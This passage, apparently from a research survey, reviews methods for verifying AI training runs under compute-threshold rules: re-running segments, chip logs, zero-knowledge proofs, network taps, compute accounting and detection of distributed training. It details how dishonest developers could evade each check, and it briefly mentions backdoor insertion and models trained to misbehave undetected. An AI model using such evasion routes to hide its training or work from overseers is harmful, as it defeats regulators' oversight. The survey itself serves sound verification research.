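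*SciCheck* reduces the storage by choosing segments during the run, so the developer can delete the others after each epoch. The random numbers used to choose them come from a source created after the developer commits that epoch's checkpoints, such as the next block of a public blockchain. The developer therefore cannot prepare a few honest segments for inspection, as Fang's forger did. Developers often train language models for only about one epoch, so they would have to commit checkpoints more often than once per epoch, perhaps every hour.

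Random sampling is as unlikely to catch rare false segments as it is to catch rare pirated files. A developer that joins two runs needs only one false segment, where they meet, and if that is one segment in a million, 300 draws have a 0.03% chance of finding it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore favours running tests that take little compute on every segment, as Choi and colleagues do. It also proposes requiring the code to have the structure of ordinary training. Without such a rule, a developer could include a line that loads hidden weights from a file, and the verifier's re-run would load the same file and match.

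A developer can also mislead a verifier with a transcript in which every segment is correct. The developer in the earlier synthetic data example spent 7 × 10^24 FLOP on training and 4 × 10^24 on writing the training text. If its transcript covers only the training, a verifier could repeat every step, find them all correct and arrive at a total below the EU threshold. Re-running would also miss a whole run that the developer left out. It cannot show that the developer had a licence for a book either, because the licence does not change the book's effect on the weights.

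### Matching transcripts with chip logs

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed using logs on the chips to find missing transcripts. Firmware (the basic software built into a device) would occasionally log a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. Inspectors would later pick chips at random and read their logs. For each snapshot, the developer would have to produce a transcript that leads to those weights, and the two sides would check it by re-running parts of it. The developer could keep the data and weights confidential by showing inspectors only hashes of them, except in a secure setting. If the developer had no transcript for a snapshot, that would be evidence of an undeclared run.

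The sampling formula applies to chips as well as segments. If a developer owns 100,000 chips and used 10,000 of them for a hidden run, an inspector who picks 30 at random has a 96% chance of including at least one of those 10,000. Detecting the run also requires that the sampled chip logged a snapshot during it.

This is a considerable improvement on checking only the transcripts that a developer offers. But inspectors can sample only chips they know about, so Shavit would have governments track each chip from the factory. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use by 2023, many without the security features that the scheme needs. The firmware would also have to withstand government hackers. Shavit presents the proposal as a design with unsolved problems.

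### Why two chips disagree

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000 because rounding removes each 4, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. An AI chip splits long sums among thousands of small processors, and different models of chip split them differently. Some chips also round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round twice. Over many training steps, these small differences can produce clearly different weights.

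Re-running short segments keeps the difference from the original run small, but a verifier still has to tolerate some error, and a dishonest developer can try to hide changes within that tolerance. *Hawkeye* (2026) objects that nobody has shown that such tolerances are safe against someone who deliberately exploits them.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) presents a way to remove the difference between chips' results entirely. The developer calculates with more digits than it needs and rounds the output of each layer. Results from two chips then nearly always round to the same number. The rounded numbers differ only when the original results fall on either side of a rounding boundary, as 2.4999 and 2.5001 do when rounding to whole numbers. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor copies that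 choice in close cases.

The auditor repeats the whole run and builds a Merkle tree of checkpoints to compare with the developer's. If the roots differ, the two sides work down the trees to the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With a million checkpoints, this takes about 20 comparisons. A judge then has to repeat only the short stretch of training before that checkpoint to see who is right.

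Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights on three types of NVIDIA chip when training an image model with 23 million weights and when fine-tuning a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The rounding log for GPT-2 used about 20 megabytes per step, although the auditor needed only around 20 of the millions of entries. A dishonest developer could choose among the possible roundings, but this would give it little control over the model and would not let it install a backdoor of its choice.

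### Exact replay at larger scale

*Verde* (2025) introduced a different remedy, a software library called RepOps that makes every chip add numbers in the same order. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at the company Gensyn describe using it to train a complete language model. They trained the model, which has 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100 chips in just under 28 days of active training. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a step on a single NVIDIA chip, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor, and should get exactly the same weights.

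Exact replay needs no error tolerance, so even one undeclared document in a step should change that step's hash. The verifier still has to check the right step out of 80,957. Donaghy and colleagues hope that many volunteers will each check a few steps and together cover the whole run. Random sampling would take a lot of compute because the published checkpoints divide the run into only about 810 segments, so replaying 300 of them would repeat more than a third of the training.

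The main drawback is that the reproducible software was about five times slower than standard software on the same 48 chips, and nearly seven times slower when it also hashed every step. At five times slower, a 90-day run would take 15 months. Part of the hashing delay should be avoidable, since the hashing ran on the host computer and Gensyn plans to move it onto the AI chips. The run was also small, using about 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP by the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B.

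*Hawkeye* would avoid slowing down the developer, which trains with its normal software and tells the verifier which chip it used. The method reproduces on an ordinary processor the exact arithmetic that a given NVIDIA chip uses to multiply matrices, the most important operation in training. Its results matched the chips' perfectly on matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. This is promising, but a full replay would also have to reproduce the other operations and the way thousands of chips combine their results.

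The software from Liu and Sharma re-runs steps during training, on the developer's own machines. At the 1% rate they tested, it would check 1,000 steps of a 100,000-step run. If 0.3% of the steps used undeclared data, the sampling formula gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. In their tests, the software reliably detected added data, which the memory test cannot do. It fingerprints the weights with a sketch, a set of combined values that is quick to compute. A developer that edits the weights between steps would have to change very many of them to leave the sketch intact. Liu and Sharma tried to train a model to misbehave without changing its sketch, but could not do so without damaging its normal behaviour. The method depends on the developer being unable to tamper with the checking program.

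An outside verifier who re-runs segments has to load the developer's data, weights and code, which are among its most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues suggest doing this on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, so that only hashes and test results leave it. The verifier would also need chips similar to the developer's, or software that can replay the computation exactly.

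## Zero-knowledge proofs of a training run

A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to support a claim about a training run without giving an outsider access to its data, weights or code. The developer would do the calculations itself and send the verifier a short file that proves the claim and reveals nothing else.

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) defines what a zero-knowledge proof of training should achieve. The developer commits to a dataset and a finished model, then proves that the declared training method produces that model from that dataset. A developer could use this to show that a run stayed below 10^25 FLOP without revealing the model's size or design. It could also show that every training example came from a dataset whose Merkle root it had already published, without revealing the examples.

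To create the proof, software translates the calculation into a huge set of equations, called constraints, which all hold only if the developer did every operation correctly. It then condenses them into a few checks at random points. A single false equation would almost certainly make one of these checks fail.

### How far existing proofs have got

Verifying a proof often takes less than a second, but creating one takes far more work than the calculation it proves. Early systems therefore handled only small models. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented one such system, Kaizen. It needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image classifier with 10 million weights, according to a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

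*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reviews the proof systems for language models, the largest of which handle models with 13 billion weights. One of these, *zkLLM*, takes up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through the model. Another, *VeriLoRA*, proves one step of fine-tuning in about 250 seconds, but only for a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. At that speed, proving a million steps on one chip would take almost eight years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that proving a whole frontier run would cost about 500,000 times as much as training, or $50 trillion for a $100 million run.

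The computation needed to prove inference, the ordinary use of a finished model, is falling quickly. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. In August 2026 the start-up Attestable reported proving 53 tokens per second on one H100 chip for Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion weights. The technology company noze, in *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, points out that Attestable had not named its proof system or published a security analysis, so outsiders could not assess the result. Attestable also converts all matrix multiplications to whole numbers, which would cause problems in a proof of training.

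### Exact arithmetic and rounding

Fast proofs rely on shortcuts that work only when arithmetic is exact. Suppose a verifier wants to check that C is the product of two matrices, A and B, each with 16,384 rows and columns. Llama 3.1 405B has weight matrices of this size. Repeating the multiplication takes 4.4 × 10^12 individual multiplications. Freivalds' algorithm instead picks a random column of numbers, r, and compares

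A(Br) with Cr,

which takes only about 8 × 10^8. If C is wrong, the two results almost certainly differ. If C is right they are equal, because in exact arithmetic it makes no difference which multiplication comes first.

AI chips round intermediate results, so A(Br) and Cr differ slightly even when C is exactly what the chip produced, and the check rejects honest work.

Earlier systems avoid this by converting the model to whole numbers and proving that version's computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the mismatch with the original model acceptable for inference. In training, however, the proof would describe a run that ends in different weights from the developer's. Developers could remove the mismatch by training in 8-bit whole numbers with exact sums, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues know of no frontier model pre-trained entirely that way.

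### A design for a frontier run

Their own design keeps the chips' rounded arithmetic and checks small random samples of it:

1. Before training, the developer writes a specification of one training step, including the layers, the number formats, the order of the data and the order in which the chips add numbers. It publishes one hash that covers the specification, the root of the dataset and the root of the starting weights. It can also commit to limits, such as a maximum FLOP total. The specification stays secret.
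2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that the result follows the specification.
3. During the run, the developer's chips hash six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so this produces 756 roots per step. The developer publishes them in a chain, in which each entry depends on the ones before it.
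4. Devices on the cables between machines, called taps, hash the data that passes through.
5. The auditor committed to a secret random number before the run. It reveals the number once the developer's record is frozen, and the number determines which steps, layers and individual results the developer must prove.
6. The developer reloads the weights for those steps and repeats the work on its own chips. It then proves that the sampled results are correct and match the published roots. If a result crossed the network, it must also match the tap's hash.

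To check a sampled result, the proof software follows the chip's multiplications, additions and rounding in the same order. This takes about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition, which would be hopelessly expensive for every number in a step. The auditor therefore samples 4,605 numbers from each matrix product. If 1% of the numbers in it are false, the chance of missing them all is

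0.99^4,605 ≈ 10^−20.

Sampling reduces the work for a full step of Llama 3.1 405B by a factor of roughly 100,000.

The limits from the first step apply throughout the run. Each proof includes a running FLOP total, and the developer cannot create a valid proof if the total exceeds the limit it committed to. But the developer proves only the sampled steps, so the total is correct only if the record includes every step.

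### Why the network needs taps

Without taps, every hash in the record comes from the developer, which could invent a run and publish mutually consistent hashes for it. The proofs would then confirm only that the invented numbers fit together.

The developer that trained for 90 days but reports only 25 could again jump from random weights to the day-65 weights, this time in a single false step that random sampling would probably miss. Taps in place from the start would have hashed 65 days of traffic that is missing from the record.

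The auditor can find extra steps simply by counting. In a large run, the machines exchange data at every step, so the number of exchanges should match the number of steps in the record. Undeclared layers would also add traffic. For undeclared data, the auditor asks the developer to show that the inputs to randomly chosen steps came from the committed dataset. If the developer trained on α times as much data as it declared, Q of these checks catch it with probability

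1 − α^(−Q).

Seven checks are enough for a 99% chance of catching a developer that used twice the declared data, and 49 are enough if it used 10% more than declared. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the proofs needed to check a compute limit in these ways would cost $15,000 to $25,000 for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

Each tap would have to hash at least 400 gigabits per second, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want an open design that outsiders can verify, but none exists yet. As a stopgap, they suggest programmable network cards with signed software, which are easier to install but easier for a well-equipped attacker to subvert. Someone also has to work out which bytes on the cable correspond to which numbers in the model, because NVIDIA's communication software arranges the data differently depending on its settings and has no fixed public format. The security analysis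 assumes that nobody has compromised the taps or set them up to help the developer.

Taps also cover only the machines they are attached to. The developer could train for 65 days on other machines and declare the result as its starting weights. The main protocol fixes the starting weights but does not prove that they were random, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave that proof to a later extension. One way to provide it would be to derive the starting weights from a public program and a seed, as Choi and colleagues propose.

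### What has been measured

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add about 2% to 10% to the developer's costs for a $100 million run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Only part of this estimate is based on measurements.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the run exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% more time per step | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100 chips |
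| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated for optimised software. A simpler version adds 1.6–3.3% |
| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps | Less than 0.1% | Estimated from a size of 81 terabytes |
| Proving one full step | 7 hours on 1,024 chips, or about $14,000 | Calculated from an assumed proving speed |
| About 10,600 proofs over the run, ten of them for full steps | $326,000, or 0.33% | Calculated from the same assumption |

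The largest item has the best support, but the test was small compared with the training of Llama 3.1 405B, for which Meta used up to 16,384 chips. The overhead of repeatability also rose with the length of the passages, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 8.2% at 8,192, and Meta used much longer passages late in training. Large runs usually also split each layer among the chips in a machine, which must then exchange data. The best repeatable method that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tested cut the speed of those transfers by 64%. They expect most of the delay to overlap with other work but have not tested this in a full run.

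The estimate of the compute needed for proving is more doubtful because it assumes that a full training step processes 2,048 tokens. If Meta had spread its 15.6 trillion tokens over a million steps, each step would have processed 15.6 million, more than 7,000 times as many. An auditor would have to sample from thousands of pieces of each step or use far more compute to prove the whole step.

Exact checks can also reject an honest developer. Chips make silent errors, perhaps 100 to 1,000 in a run of this size, and each looks the same as a deliberate change. A dishonest developer could try to claim that its changes were chip errors.

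Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept is possible within about 36 months, or by mid-2029, and expect special-purpose verification chips to take six to ten years. Their timetable depends on progress on 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the part of a training step that works out how to adjust the weights, in the same arithmetic the training chips use. Nobody has done this for a language model with even a million weights, and Llama 3.1 405B has about 400,000 times as many. They acknowledge that a fundamental obstacle to this step would force them to redesign the protocol. The word "possible" in their title is therefore a forecast, but it is detailed and other researchers can test it piece by piece.

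One of the three has since sought funding on Manifund to continue the work, starting with compute limits for pre-training. According to the proposal, *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), the most likely failure is that no protocol turns out to be both secure against attack and affordable.

Other researchers would also use network taps but rely less on zero-knowledge proofs. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would tap every data cable between a cluster and the outside world and hash the traffic, so that an auditor could later demand the data behind any hash. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a related design that would check this data by re-running the computation in an isolated facility, with zero-knowledge proofs as a second option if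 they mature. Putting re-running first is sensible for now because it already works on real models, though developers would have to trust the facility with their secrets.

### How well the design fits current models

The design covers the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights on every token, in a single data centre. Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is a dense model, but many newer models are mixtures of experts, in which a small routing network sends each token to a few of many groups of weights. Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, has about 1 trillion weights and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. The developer can't write the routing into the specification in advance because it depends on the data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest committing to the routing choices at every step and settling ties by a fixed rule. This looks like a manageable addition.

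Reinforcement learning is harder to cover, as it was for Proof-of-Training-Data, because the model writes much of the training data during the run. The developer would have to commit to the random seeds behind the model's answers and prove that the committed model produced them. If another model gives the rewards, the developer would need to prove that model's training as well. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with mathematics and coding tasks, where a fixed program can mark the answers.

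The hardware leaves two other gaps. When a run spans several data centres, different organisations may control the links between them, and the auditor needs reliable hashes from all of them. The chips inside a machine, typically eight, exchange results over connections that the taps can't monitor, so the auditor has only the developer's own hashes for those results.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe each of these as an extension that would not require a new design. But a current frontier model may need several of them at once, and nobody has yet demonstrated the basic version. They also argue that a proof limited to pre-training would be useful because pre-training is still the largest part of training compute. However, such a proof would establish only a minimum for total compute, and a developer that claims to be below a legal threshold needs to prove a maximum.

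### Comparing training data with an owner's records

A proof that a run used a committed dataset does not reveal what the dataset contains. A developer could commit to a dataset that includes pirated books and then validly prove that it trained on that dataset. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest running a public classifier on random samples inside the proof to show that the share of flagged material is below a limit. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes a way to look for particular records.

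In Sharma's example, a bank suspects that a financial technology company trained a credit-scoring model on stolen customer records. The bank can't show the records to an auditor, because that might break data protection law. It therefore publishes a commitment to its records before the training starts. The company publishes commitments to its training data and proves that it carried out each training step correctly on that data. For each record the company committed to, the bank then proves to the auditor whether the record is also in the bank's set, without revealing any records to the auditor.

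Sharma tested the protocol on linear and logistic regression models with about two dozen weights each, using public data on credit card customers. With 256 records, proving a training step took about 3 seconds and verifying it took about half a second. In a larger test with 4,096 training records, the share that came from the bank ranged from 5% to 100%, and the auditor classified every record correctly. Sharma did not generate any fake proofs, so the test shows only that the protocol works when everyone is honest.

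The protocol has a serious gap if the company is dishonest. The company commits to its data twice, column by column for the training proof and record by record for the comparison with the bank. The protocol does not prove that the two commitments contain the same data, so the company could train on the stolen records under the first and list harmless ones under the second. Sharma assumes that the two match and makes proving it the highest priority for future work. Even with such a proof, the comparison would find only exact copies, so a company could avoid detection by slightly changing one value in each record.

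### Proofs about the finished model

Liang and colleagues prove a property of the trained weights, which avoids the computation needed to prove the training run itself. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test passages, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The developer then proves, without revealing the weights, how well the committed model predicts the passages.

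Liang and colleagues report that, for a 13-billion-weight model and 512 tokens of text, proving takes 131 seconds and verification takes less than half a second. They added up timings and estimates for separate operations on synthetic numbers to get these figures, so a complete proof for a real model could take longer. The method uses a copy of the weights converted to whole numbers, and a verifier would still have to confirm that this copy corresponds to the model the developer released.

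A zero-knowledge proof of a model's test score could help with identity claims. If a safety report gave a score and a commitment to the weights, the developer could prove that those weights achieve the score. An auditor could also use a novel as the test passage, since unusually accurate predictions may mean that the model memorised it. But the developer may have trained only on a review that quoted the novel at length. The proof doesn't show how much compute training used, because its content and the computation needed to produce it are the same whether training took a thousand steps or a million.

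## Showing that no undeclared training run took place

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that it has never trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. It hands over the records of three smaller runs, and a verifier repeats enough of each run to be satisfied that they are true. The regulator still does not know whether there was a fourth run. The three records are evidence about a fourth run only if it would have needed the same chips. If the verifier knows every chip the developer could have used, and the declared runs kept nearly all of them busy, too little capacity was left for a large secret run.

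*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, distinguishes two ways to hide a training run. A developer can do undeclared work on chips the verifier knows about or use chips unknown to the verifier. A dishonest developer will choose whichever is less likely to be noticed, so even perfect monitoring of known data centres achieves little if secret ones are easy to build.

### Correct and complete declarations

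Nuclear inspectors faced this problem in the early 1990s. Countries that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A declaration is correct if the listed material is what and where the country says it is, and complete if nothing is missing from the list. *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, explains that the agency must verify both.

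In practice, inspectors had concentrated on the facilities that each country declared. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* describes how the discovery of Iraq's undeclared nuclear activities in 1991 exposed the flaw in this approach. Iraq had used secret sites, and according to the record of that year's IAEA General Conference, Australia's delegate said that it had also secretly produced and separated plutonium in facilities under safeguards. Using a secret site is like building a secret data centre, and misusing a safeguarded facility is like running a secret job in a declared data centre.

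In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the declared plant, and the chemistry indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions over about three years. They asked to visit two sites where they suspected it had stored waste from this work, and North Korea refused. AI verifiers can't test chips for traces of past work in the same way, because a chip that trained a model last year looks just like one that did something else.

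The IAEA's existing agreements with each country gave it the authority to check completeness but, according to the Acronym Institute, only limited tools for doing so. In May 1997 the agency's board approved a model for an Additional Protocol, which the IAEA describes as the culmination of a programme to address completeness. Countries that adopt the protocol must also declare activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples there.

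The IAEA can draw its "broader conclusion", that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, only for countries with both agreements. According to Hiroshima for Peace, this conclusion means the agency has found no indication of undeclared material or activities. That is weaker than proof that there are none, but much stronger than confirmation that a list is correct. The AI equivalent of declaring centrifuge parts would be declaring chip production and sales.

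### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting is the main proposal for applying this idea to training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the process. The verifier first locates the chips and sets aside those that could not contribute to a large run. The data centre operator keeps a register of what the remaining chips did, and the verifier checks the entries, for example by re-running parts of the declared work. The operator then has to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

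*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes automating the register with a FlexHEG, a tamper-proof enclosure that holds an AI chip and a second processor. The second processor monitors the chip's work and signs a receipt for it. If three chips contributed X, Y and Z operations to a set of weights, their receipts combine into one for X + Y + Z, and the developer can show that the total is below a limit without revealing anything more. The developer shows that it did nothing else by producing receipts for all its work and proving that they add up to the full capacity of its data centres. The second processor can also certify that a chip was idle.

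Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might smuggle in computation done elsewhere, for instance by disguising it as training data. They think this problem is probably solvable.

### An unexplained 5 per cent

Suppose a developer declares 100,000 H100 chips, which it ran for 90 days at 40% utilisation. At the H100's peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, it had the capacity for

100,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

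If the verifier can account for 95% of the available computing capacity, the unexplained 5% is about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. To rule out a secret run at that threshold, the verifier has to account for almost 97% of the capacity. California's threshold is ten times as high, so accounting for about 68% would be enough.

The task gets harder as the developer's capacity grows. If the same chips run for a year, 10^25 FLOP is 0.8% of the total. With half a million chips, it is 0.16%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the measurements.

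Better algorithms also make it possible to train a more capable model with the same amount of unaccounted-for compute. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, two years from now 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP could train a model as capable as one that would take 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP today.

Small gaps can also add up. A developer could do 6 × 10^24 FLOP of undeclared work in its known data centres and another 6 × 10^24 on hidden chips. Each amount is below the overall limit of 10^25, but the total exceeds it. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

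### Where the slack comes from

The verifier can't read a chip's total operations from a meter. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to estimate how much of the capacity the declared work used, but each leaves a dishonest developer some room to hide undeclared training.

The simplest is to count the hours during which the chips were active, then work out how many hours the declared work should have taken:

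hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation).

The developer in the example declares 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP of work and a utilisation of 40%, which together account for every hour. But suppose its engineers actually achieved 43%. The declared work would then have taken about 84 days, and the chips could have done another 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP in the other six. Both utilisation figures are within the range that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, so the false declaration would be believable.

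To prevent this, the verifier would have to assume the highest utilisation anyone could plausibly achieve. An honest developer with less efficient software would then appear to have hours missing. Baker and colleagues suggest offering such developers technical help to reach the assumed figure.

A second way is to estimate the operations from the electricity the chips use. The slack in this estimate comes from recalculating intermediate results to save memory, which can add up to two operations per parameter for each token to the usual six.

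If a developer claims to have recomputed everything but stored the results instead, a quarter of its chips' operations (two in every eight) are free for something else. In the example, that is about 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The verifier could limit or ban recomputation, but a ban would make honest training considerably less efficient. The relationship between power and operations is also complicated, because it depends on the type of work, the chip's speed and its cooling.

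The third way is to compare power use and data traffic over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce. This could reveal that a developer had changed its software to free up hours. However, nobody knows how easily a developer could fit the work into fewer hours while keeping the pattern the same.

A developer subject to the EU compute threshold has a motive to understate the compute used in a training run. If it must account for all its chips, it instead has a motive to overstate that compute, because the extra hours it declares can hide secret work. It could declare the same job twice, or submit code full of calculations that its chips never performed. A regulator that required both the total for each run and an account of all the chips would make lying harder, because understating a run's compute would leave more chip hours to explain.

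Limits on network connections avoid this slack. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group can still run a model that answers users' questions, because text takes up little bandwidth, but the groups can't efficiently exchange the much larger updates that training normally requires. An inspector could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code, and wouldn't need to know how efficiently the chips worked. But the outside connections must be slow enough to prevent training even with methods designed for slow connections.

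### Finding chips that nobody declared

All of this covers only the chips on the list. The 5% in the example is the output of 5,000 H100s, and a developer could put that many in a separate building. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. There were already about 500 data centres of more than 10 megawatts, most of the industry's electricity went to work other than AI, and AI chips look much like other computers from a distance. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect a government could hide such a site fairly easily. They would rather track chips from the factory, and fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones.

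Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how an international body might show that no undeclared training run took place. It would keep a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, and post representatives at the factories that make the FlexHEG devices. It would also test a random sample of finished devices in detail. If it tested one in 1,000, it would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered devices.

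A register would miss some of the chips that companies had already sold. Baker and colleagues cite a forecast that up to 2 million H100s would ship in 2024. If a register missed 1% of these, those 20,000 chips could perform 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. Aarne and Petrie accept that some people would still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, but expect the system to work for the most powerful models.

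### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group the available methods into six layers. If fully developed, each layer would check the declared work and also check for undeclared work, so one layer could fail without defeating the others. The layers differ considerably in what they require from the developer.

| Layer | What the developer has to provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | Chips that have these features and keep them switched on | Researchers have repeatedly broken such features, and the verifier may not trust the chip's maker |
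| Network taps | Permission to install them, and traffic that is unencrypted or comes with its keys | The strongest versions require new hardware next to each chip |
| Power meters and other sensors | Permission to install them, and declarations to compare with the readings | Large margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Regular private contact with staff | A small, loyal team may keep the secret |
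| Interviews | Access to staff | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Nothing | Outsiders can't easily check the findings |

Only intelligence agencies can work entirely without the developer's cooperation. Taps and sensors produce readings that the developer did not write, but inspectors still have to be let into the data centre. These instruments also can't reveal a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Baker and colleagues propose looking for hidden data centres by tracing random samples of chips from the factory to the end of their life, which also relies on manufacturers and sellers.

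Employees can report a secret run without a formal programme, but a programme would make reporting safer. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer send all relevant staff to an office run by the verifier, for visits of equal length, so that nobody can tell who made a report. Staff could also read the parts of the developer's declarations that concern their own work. An engineer who had never heard of a secret run might still notice that a declared job never took place.

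Large projects involve many potential witnesses. Meta listed 529 contributors to Llama 3, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues expect witnesses to provide less protection as AI takes over more of the engineering, though people would still have to build and maintain the data centres.

They consider the three layers that depend on people to be the most readily available. The technical layers could probably be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress, and many of the devices do not exist yet.

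### Training split across small sites

A developer could also split training across sites too small to attract attention. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates how well this would work. The simulation assumes the strictest rule Rahman found in the literature, a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The developer keeps each site at or below that limit and connects the sites at 100 megabits a second, which is slower than the average American download speed. The developer can train for up to 740 days, while the authorities search using satellite images, power records, internet monitoring and inspections.

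In ordinary training, chips exchange updates at every step, over connections thousands of times faster than those between sites. The developer in Rahman's simulation instead uses a family of methods called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model, typically for about 20 steps, then sends a compressed summary of how the weights changed. The sites average these changes and continue training.

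This wastes some of the work. Rahman multiplies the operations performed by an efficiency factor, η, to get the compute that would have achieved the same in a single data centre:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep.

The first factor, η_H, accounts for the loss from letting the copies drift apart between exchanges, usually 2% to 10%. The second, η_comp, accounts for the loss from compressing the updates, about 1% when they are made 150 times smaller. The third, η_rep, accounts for the loss from averaging copies that have learned from different data. This loss is usually the largest, at 10% to 85% of the value of the work.

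A second penalty, χ, accounts for the limited memory at each site, which forces the developer to train a smaller model on more text than would be efficient. The model is therefore worse than the same compute could have produced. For the largest runs, each pair of sites holds one copy of the model, which adds another loss to η.

| Target | Sites | Cost of hardware | η | Compute that would give the same quality in one data centre |
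|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 0.80 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 0.37 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 0.15 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 0.39 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The loss of quality is severe at the top of the range. The developer spends $3.8 billion on hardware and gets a model it could have trained in one data centre with about a fifth of the target compute. Rahman thinks the quality penalty is too harsh for moderate cases, because developers often prefer to train a smaller model on extra text so that it is cheaper to run.

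The targets in the table are already adjusted for η. EU law counts the operations that contribute to the model, however inefficiently, and the 34 sites perform about 2.7 × 10^25 of them. On Rahman's figures, about 13 sites would be enough to cross the EU threshold. But the AI Act does not require anyone to register a cluster, so a developer that wanted to evade it would not need to split up its chips. It could use one data centre for about a third of the $31 million and report a false total. Rahman's result matters mainly for future rules that rely on finding large clusters.

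### How far the simulation extrapolates

Rahman based the efficiency factors on experiments with models of up to 16 billion weights and at most 16 copies. The simulation extends them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, has 72.7 billion weights and used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU threshold. It went better than the simulation predicted, which gives some support to the lower rows of costs. Rahman acknowledges substantial uncertainty about the exact figures for runs above 10^26 FLOP.

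Some assumptions favour the developer. The simulation assumes that it has tens of trillions of tokens of good text without repetition, and the costs include hardware but not buildings, electricity or staff. The limit of 740 days also assumes that a treaty has already slowed AI progress. Rahman calculates that, at the current pace, a run that started later with better chips and methods would overtake any run longer than about four and a half months. The developer would need more than five times as many chips to do the same work in four and a half months.

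### The chance of being noticed

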